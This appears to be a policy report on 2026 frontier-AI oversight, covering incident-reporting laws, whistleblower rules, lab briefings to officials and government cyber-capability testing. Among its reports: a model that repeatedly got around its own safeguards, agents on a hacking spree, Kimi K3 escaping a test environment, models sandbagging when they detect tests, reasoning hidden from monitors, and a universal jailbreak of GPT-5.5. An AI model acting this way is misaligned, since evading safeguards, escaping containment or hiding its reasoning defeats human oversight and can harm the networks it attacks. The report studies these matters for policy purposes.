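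Almost none of what the state receives becomes public. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are all exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. CalMatters (2025) wrote that legislators and the governor will receive the incident reports, but the statute only permits officials to send them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and does not require it. The clause that permits this does not mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether California could forward them to the NSA or CAISI, even though they are the reports most likely to describe an unreleased model.

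### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's thresholds and definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall outside New York's act too.

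It is stricter in other ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Developers must also send the office the same quarterly summaries on internal use, unless it agrees to another schedule, and it may share the summaries with other government bodies. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

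The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive while training is still under way. But the notice establishes only that a large model exists or soon will, and officials still need evidence of what the model can do.

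Much of that evidence comes through the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories give the EU AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model's capabilities, risks and safeguards by the time they place the model on the European market. The act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

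The act is weakest on models used only inside a company. Its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. A recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code or generates the training data for a commercial successor might not qualify for this exclusion, so lawyers can argue either way about a model like Model 2. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office might never hear of such a model.

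| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Same | 10^25 operations |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the code |
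| Models in internal use only | Risk summaries, normally every three months; incidents | Same | Disputed |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets; the Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

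A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue risks a penalty of $1 million for a missed report in California and up to $300 million for a breach of the EU act.

### Filings and enforcement in 2026

California has published no figures on how many reports it has received, and *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page through which developers file them with the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), gives no counts. Cal OES must produce an annual report from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do so from a year later. Both offices will combine incidents and remove names, so a reader may learn how many incidents there were but not whose models were involved.

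Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are complying, and the state may have trouble too. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues see the law more favourably, as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. But they too want California to strengthen its ability to assess models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

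No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December. The state's main action against an AI company in 2026 began with an attack that was already public, as Americans for Responsible Innovation had expected of such actions. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena, a legal demand for information. Bonta sued in November. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators. The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta used these laws to sue over experimental models that SB 53's incident rules had missed, but only after the damage was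 done.

### What an employee can take to officials

Employees can tell officials what a company has left out, but until recently their contracts could make doing so cost them money. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

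SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies that stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and from retaliating against one who does. It also protects reports to a manager, or to a covered colleague with power to investigate. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. In court, the employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then meet a more demanding standard, showing by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

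Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform directors every quarter. They must withhold a report from any director accused in it.

These protections are strong, but they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The researchers who first see a jump in ability probably do not qualify unless safety is part of their job. The late amendments also removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' objections to these changes. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but does little for an engineer who has seen something dangerous but legal. New York's final act has no whistleblower section (MultiState,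 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Duball relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One of them confirmed having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, which were helping to review the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators or reporters, though the employees might have been protected if they had sent the same information to the attorney general.

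An ordinary non-disclosure agreement still binds employees in most situations, including most conversations about what an unreleased model can do. Trade secret law also restricts what they can disclose. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If a covered employee warns officials of a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects them from dismissal, but their protection against a federal trade secret claim is less certain.

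The rules on classified information are stricter still. An employee who has learned classified details through the government's cyber tests may share them only with people who have both clearance and authority to receive them, such as certain inspectors general. Sharing them with anyone else can be a crime, and SB 53 does not change this. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The nondisclosure terms of a pre-release access agreement could be such a contract, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

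### Federal proposals in late 2026

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees across the industry, whatever their job, who report AI security flaws or violations. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from approaching the government, including Congress. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers could warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

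The bill has support outside Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the committee that has to consider it. But as of June 2026, LegisLetter had recorded no action since the bill was referred to that committee in May 2025. If the bill does not pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Grassley will have to introduce it again.

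Other proposals would place duties on AI companies. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. That bill is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so officials would learn little from it about a new model's ability to hack or do research.

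The Great American AI Act could change the most, because it would set up a federal framework for transparency, assessment and security testing and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the act was still a discussion draft in December and that nobody had formally introduced it. As written, it could well override SB 53's requirements for quarterly summaries and incident reports. Whether officials then knew more or less than they do now would depend on what the federal framework required instead. California's legislators opened their new session with bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself, and the draft could block some of them.

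## Private briefings and the decisions that followed

No statute requires an AI company to brief officials privately, or sets out what it must tell them if it does. Executives and officials arrange these meetings themselves and seldom publish what they discussed. Even so, several of the US government's most important decisions about AI in 2026 came after such meetings. At least one of those decisions kept a finished model from most customers.

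### How a briefing works

Either the developer or the government can ask for a meeting. OpenAI announced its chief executive's July visit to Washington a week ahead. In early August, administration officials called in executives from the largest developers and told them the government would review new models, according to a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The stated aim was to make sure nobody could use the models to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. Sometimes a discovery prompts the conversation, as when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

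The company usually decides what to show, including which results go on the slides. A live demonstration is stronger evidence because officials see the model do something, as they did in 2024 when OpenAI showed them a reasoning model code-named Strawberry. But the company also picks the task. Suppose a model can solve only 5% of problems of a certain kind. If staff try 50 of them beforehand, the chance of at least one success to present is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Test results are more useful if they come with the number of attempts and the failures. Officials can judge a claim best when the company hands over something the government's own specialists can check without the model, such as a proof or a software flaw.

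Officials leave with notes, an impression, and perhaps a copy of the slides. They do not get to use the model itself unless the briefing leads to pre-release access.

A company may brief officials because it wants quick approval, settled rules or a government contract, or because it needs them to act on a danger it cannot fix alone. A briefing also puts a warning on record, which could help the company if the model later did harm.

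### Altman's visit in July 2026

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, told reporters in Washington on 21 July that Sam Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers on a new family of models. Lehane promised "some really interesting capabilities", particularly for work, according to *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

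Lehane also said openly that OpenAI wanted a national standard and a review process that would get leading American models to cybersecurity specialists at home and in allied countries. He cited the Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 a few days earlier as a reason to hurry. The model rivalled the best American ones, and its release set off a fall in technology shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, which the administration was considering, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was in Washington that week to lobby for something similar.

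Five days after Lehane spoke, Constantin relayed a fuller preview from Axios. Altman would present the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, "teams of agentic AI" that divide up complex business tasks, and a safety record that included a model repeatedly getting around its own safeguards. Constantin also cited a company figure that OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting departments ran more than 85% of their AI work through agents. This is a share of the departments' AI work, not of all their work, and it does not measure how well the agents did it.

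Altman met lawmakers on Wednesday 29 July. Sina's *AI政策期限临近之际，OpenAI奥尔特曼本周前往华盛顿* (2026), relaying Politico in Chinese, had listed Bessent, White House officials and members of both parties among those he expected to see. After the meetings he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) lists the topics as the new models, the Hugging Face breach, regulation and future oversight. The breach was already public, so Altman's willingness to discuss it is weak evidence of candour. The administration dated its testing framework two days after these meetings. It has withheld both the framework's text and the deliberations behind it, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman changed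 anything.

The preview is hard to compare with the product because they may have been different models. The pitch centred on the unit distance model, which OpenAI has reportedly switched off. Customers got GPT-6 Astra 36 days after the meetings. Astra's series of results on long-stalled mathematical problems bore out the claims about research. At ordinary work, its lead over the previous model was large on command-line tasks but very small in software engineering.

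Sales did not rise sharply either. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), a news digest, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been flat since September, when Astra launched, and was almost a fifth below the company's forecast for the quarter. Revenue also depends on prices and competitors, but Lehane had singled out work as the area where the new family would do especially well. The digest also reports a finding by Britain's AISI that Astra can solve demanding problems without showing its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

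The timing of the visit limited what officials could learn. OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability nine days later, based on tests from the previous few days. If Astra was among the models that Altman previewed, officials heard about it before OpenAI had the finding that would have mattered most to them. Even if Altman was honest on 29 July, what he told them could have been out of date by 7 August.

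### Claude Mythos

Anthropic had a much worse relationship with the administration when it began discussing Mythos. The Defense Department had clashed with the company over the military's use of its models and, with Trump's approval, had designated it a supply-chain risk, which began the removal of Claude from government systems. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House in mid-April, shortly after the company published the Mythos system card. He met Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and both sides called the meeting "productive".

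Officials had more to go on than what Amodei told them. Two days after the meeting, Axios reported that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview and that its use was spreading within the Defense Department, despite the designation. The Slop, which relays the story, notes that Reuters had not verified it and that the NSA, the Pentagon and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Defense One (2026) later supported the main point, reporting that the NSA's red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had used Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic set up this programme in April to give selected researchers and organisations early access, and later expanded it to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

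In June the red teams lost their access. In remarks published by the Economist, an official explained that the teams' authority to use Mythos had come through Glasswing. The agency probably best equipped to test the model therefore had no separate arrangement for access.

The White House was slower to form a view. On 4 May, almost four weeks after Anthropic published the system card, officials were still "scrambling" to understand the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). They were also weighing a government safety review, which became part of Executive Order 14409 in June. One of Axios' two sources said that the review was in the works before Mythos came out, so the model probably made the review more urgent but didn't prompt it.

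Anthropic limited Mythos to selected users from the start, without waiting for an order, and worked with officials for weeks before widening the programme.

### The June export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict which foreign buyers can obtain a technology, but US rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This may explain why, according to the New York Times article, the ban on foreigners using Mythos shut out some of the people who had invented it.

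Anthropic temporarily switched the models off altogether. A company would struggle to do anything narrower if it cannot establish every user's nationality and its own engineers fall under the ban. The government soon lifted the ban.

Very little public evidence shows what officials knew when they imposed the controls. They could have learned about the models from CAISI, which had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, from the NSA, which had worked with the earlier Mythos Preview, or from Anthropic's published assessments. But none of this establishes that a test of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 prompted the controls. The quick reversal is equally consistent with a real problem that Anthropic then fixed and with a hasty decision. The New York Times article leans towards haste, describing an administration that had "veered wildly" between leaving the industry alone and restricting it.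 Claims Journal mentions Silicon Valley's objections to the ad hoc way officials were restricting new models.

Whatever the reason, companies now had grounds to fear that describing a dangerous ability in a briefing could lead to a ban.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Twelve days later, on Wednesday 24 June, Altman told OpenAI staff at a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. Two people familiar with the session described it to The Information. One said Altman had called this approach the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

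Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the request came out of OpenAI's conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, and during the preview they would approve access "customer by customer". Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Both accounts describe conversations rather than a test result, although OpenAI's agreement with CAISI would have allowed officials to test the model.

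The index of withheld records from the Protect Democracy lawsuit makes the leak more credible. The earliest message it lists to a company about trusted partners is from 25 June, the day after Altman spoke to staff, though the date does not prove that the message was about GPT-5.6.

OpenAI complied and, in Bloomberg's words, made "significant changes" at the government's request before releasing the models. In return, it avoided the public controls imposed on Anthropic. By mid-July the arrangement covered both companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, now needed government approval. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, who disputed the White House's claim that participation was voluntary. The dispute is partly about what "voluntary" means, because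 no law obliged OpenAI to accept, but it had just seen the government use a law against its main rival.

### The NSA and cryptography

The last case began with a discovery. Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. RSA, an older method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into primes. In elliptic curve cryptography, a user picks a secret number *k* and publishes the point *kP*, the sum of *k* copies of a known point *P* on a curve. A computer can work out *kP* from *k* almost instantly. The best general method in the open literature for recovering *k* from *kP* on the common 256-bit curves takes about 2^128 steps, far more than any computer could manage.

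On 2 December 2026 the NSA told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics and meant to withstand quantum computers. In *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, Tangermann (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems". His headline went further than the notice by saying that the labs had broken major protocols.

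The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. People familiar with the matter said that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted a small team, working closely with the NSA, to do any further research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The Financial Times separately reported that unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies had prompted the public warning, rather than four papers on attacking post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Two people familiar with the disclosures told the newspaper that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects many websites, banks and email services.

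*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a broader account, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials acted on this forecast partly because they feared China might steal the work. VandeHei dates the private conversations back to the summer and could not establish whether every company had paused.

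Officials could check more in this case than in the others, because the NSA's own cryptographers can examine a claimed mathematical weakness without access to the model. The New York Times also reported that the agency had spent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards and had closely guarded the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the disclosures concerned algorithms now in use. But no agency has announced that it reproduced the companies' results.

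Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI replied in a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that their researchers had "separately" found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact timing. They neither confirmed nor denied the request to pause, but argued against the idea behind it, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

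OpenAI had already taken a step towards a pause. In mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI systems on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". Faisal cites The Information for this. It is not publicly known whether Chen was responding to the NSA or acting on his own judgement.

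*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report of 7 December that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October, and that OpenAI had replicated it in November. "Replicated" may mean that OpenAI's researchers knew what Anthropic had found before they looked, rather than finding it separately. If so, their result confirms the weakness but is little evidence of how easily a third party would discover it. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) narrows the claim further, to a weaker version of the method.

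Officials' accounts of the danger seemed to conflict. The NSA wrote in its own notice of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other bodies wrote that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They differed partly because the NSA's phrase covered existing worries about quantum computers as well as the new discoveries.

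Both statements could also be mathematically true. Suppose, for illustration, that a new attack cut the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^100. That would be a remarkable result, about 270 million times faster, but a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would still need around 40,000 years. Officials would have good reason to replace 256-bit curves before anyone improved the attack, but they would have no grounds for telling people that their bank accounts were exposed.

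*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated effort to calm the public after a confusing week. The White House circulated the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The coordination probably made the message clearer, but it also means that outsiders should not count the government and the companies as two independent sources on how serious the weakness is.

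On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, and the headline of Barrett (2026), *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, gives its position. That position could be true even if the agency had asked for a halt in one narrow field. VandeHei makes a larger claim, that the administration has secretly "rejected or pulled back several models", but nobody has yet documented it. If the claim is true, the published executive order describes only part of the control that officials exercise.

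### Warning or lobbying?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, for instance by backing requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Sacks was answering a public essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about "appropriate fear" of AI. The charge was therefore not about a private briefing, but it could easily be applied to one, because a company may risk little by describing its model as dangerous, and the description also advertises how powerful the model is.

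The July visit fits this interpretation best. OpenAI wanted speedy approval, its chief executive arrived two days before the date on the rules, and the known parts of the presentation were either already public or impossible for officials to check on the spot. Anthropic has also cultivated both parties, hiring former Biden officials and later adding Chris Liddell, who served in Trump's first White House, to its board. None of this is improper or incompatible with sincere concern. But officials who hear about a model mainly from people seeking a decision on it should expect those people to select information that favours their case.

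The Mythos case is harder to explain as lobbying. The NSA adopted the model while the Pentagon was trying to expel its maker, so the agency had little reason to flatter Anthropic. If Anthropic hoped to gain by frightening officials, it did badly, because within weeks the government had forced the company's two newest models off the market. That outcome does not settle what Anthropic intended, since its strategy may have failed.

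In the cryptography case, the companies gave officials something that specialists could verify, and the disclosure had drawbacks for the companies themselves. It revealed that their own systems needed urgent work, which both now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and it reportedly led to a request to stop research. Other companies also took the warning seriously. Google, one of six other technology firms that received briefings, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would warn users away from sites relying on certain certificate keys that use P-256, a very common elliptic curve. Google may have had other reasons, but the change is consistent with the weakness that the New York Times described a few days later.

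Even here the companies had interests to protect. They urged everyone to replace vulnerable systems, and in the same statement they defended their freedom to continue the research that had exposed the weaknesses.

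## How officials test capability claims

Officials can check most claims about an AI model only by running it, because the claims concern what the model will do when people use it. They first have to turn the claim into something they can measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, at the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026, of "a leap" in the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers can't measure a leap directly, but they can count how often one version of the model completes a fixed set of hacking tasks with a fixed amount of computing, then compare the result with what people or other models achieve. The choices they make in designing the test can raise or lower the estimate.

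### Version and access

A company may keep training a model while officials test it, so the two sides have to agree on which checkpoint to test. If the final version has had more training, the officials' estimate of its capabilities will probably be too low. The estimate may be too high if the company later makes the model more cautious or shrinks it to reduce running costs.

AISI ran its first published tests of Mythos Preview on an early checkpoint, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, which led some people to conclude that Mythos was nothing special.

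Companies also sell one model in several forms. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter, so officials who test only the standard form rely on OpenAI's judgement about when it does.

Safeguards change between versions too. AISI's experts found a single method that got prohibited answers from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final set, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's finding therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and the updated ones may be better.

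Limited access usually means fewer tests and wider margins of error. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published a week after Moonshot launched the model. The British and American testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Such an estimate is too high or too low if the model is unusually good or bad at the skill that benchmark measures.

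### Choosing the tasks

Government testers measure hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag task, which tests one skill at a time, the model must find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must carry out a chain of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

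Leaked questions can inflate a score, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. CAISI tried to avoid this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and chose them all before seeing any results. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%.

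The evidence doesn't show that leaked questions explain the whole difference. DeepSeek's model also did badly on a public hacking test, scoring 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited its model.

Tests that are too easy can hide progress. When two models score close to the maximum, a tester cannot tell how much better one of them is. Epoch AI gives this as another reason people underrated Mythos Preview. Easy conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that takes over the simulated network might fail against a well-run company.

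### Drawing out the model's best performance

Testers have to work out how to get good work from a model, a process they call elicitation, and small details matter. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers used the developer's own prompt for mathematics, which asks only for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score in a set format. Without it, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. A developer's engineers have more time than government testers to learn such details, so official estimates tend to be too low. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that its results probably understate open models slightly for this reason.

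Computing budgets matter even more. Testers usually set them in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests in which each model gets only 2.5 million tokens per task, so that results stay comparable over the years. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and the strongest models were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money could presumably get further.

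CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, the separate filters that a company places around a model, so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. These versions could still refuse because of their training, so some scores may still be a little low. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers repeated the request until it complied.

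A model may also recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the files look artificial or the network has no real users. If it then holds back, testers will underestimate its ability. In a test of safeguards, a model that behaves better when it notices the test will look safer than it is. Testers can disguise some tests and compare the results, or read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. AISI's two accounts of its Mythos tests and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 describe no such check. Reading the reasoning is less reliable with a model like Astra, which does not always write its reasoning out.

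Finally, a model can cheat on a test. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from an outside party's test environment onto the open internet. If a model can look up the answers, its score is a poor measure of its ability to work them out, although the escape itself is worth knowing about.

### Comparing and reporting

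Knowing how long a task takes people helps readers interpret a model's score, but these times are less exact than they look. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the hacking tasks in its time-limit series and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and AISI had timed people on few of those. If the estimates are too long, the models will look more capable than they are.

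CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, takes the chance of success to be 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), and finds the values that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI publishes, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. Under this formula, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time.

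The method assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models, which is only roughly true. A single score for hacking ability can't show that one model is better at some hacking tasks and worse at others. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, 70.5% to 65.6%, but Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 at writing exploits on ExploitBench, 57.2% to 40.7%.

Scores also depend on how successes are counted. Epoch AI notes that on its internal ranges, OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts and counts a success if any of them works. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five would pass that test 97% of the time. AISI counts every attempt, so the same model would score about 20%. Both measures are legitimate, since an attacker may need to succeed only once, but the two scores aren't comparable.

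### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the first results, from April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens.

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial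 part.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

AISI then received the newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

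These samples are small, so a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally able, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes on The Last Ones about 18% of the time by chance. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. When Digital Today reported AISI's earlier results, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten attempts. Digital Today also reported scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, a difference too small to show which model was better.

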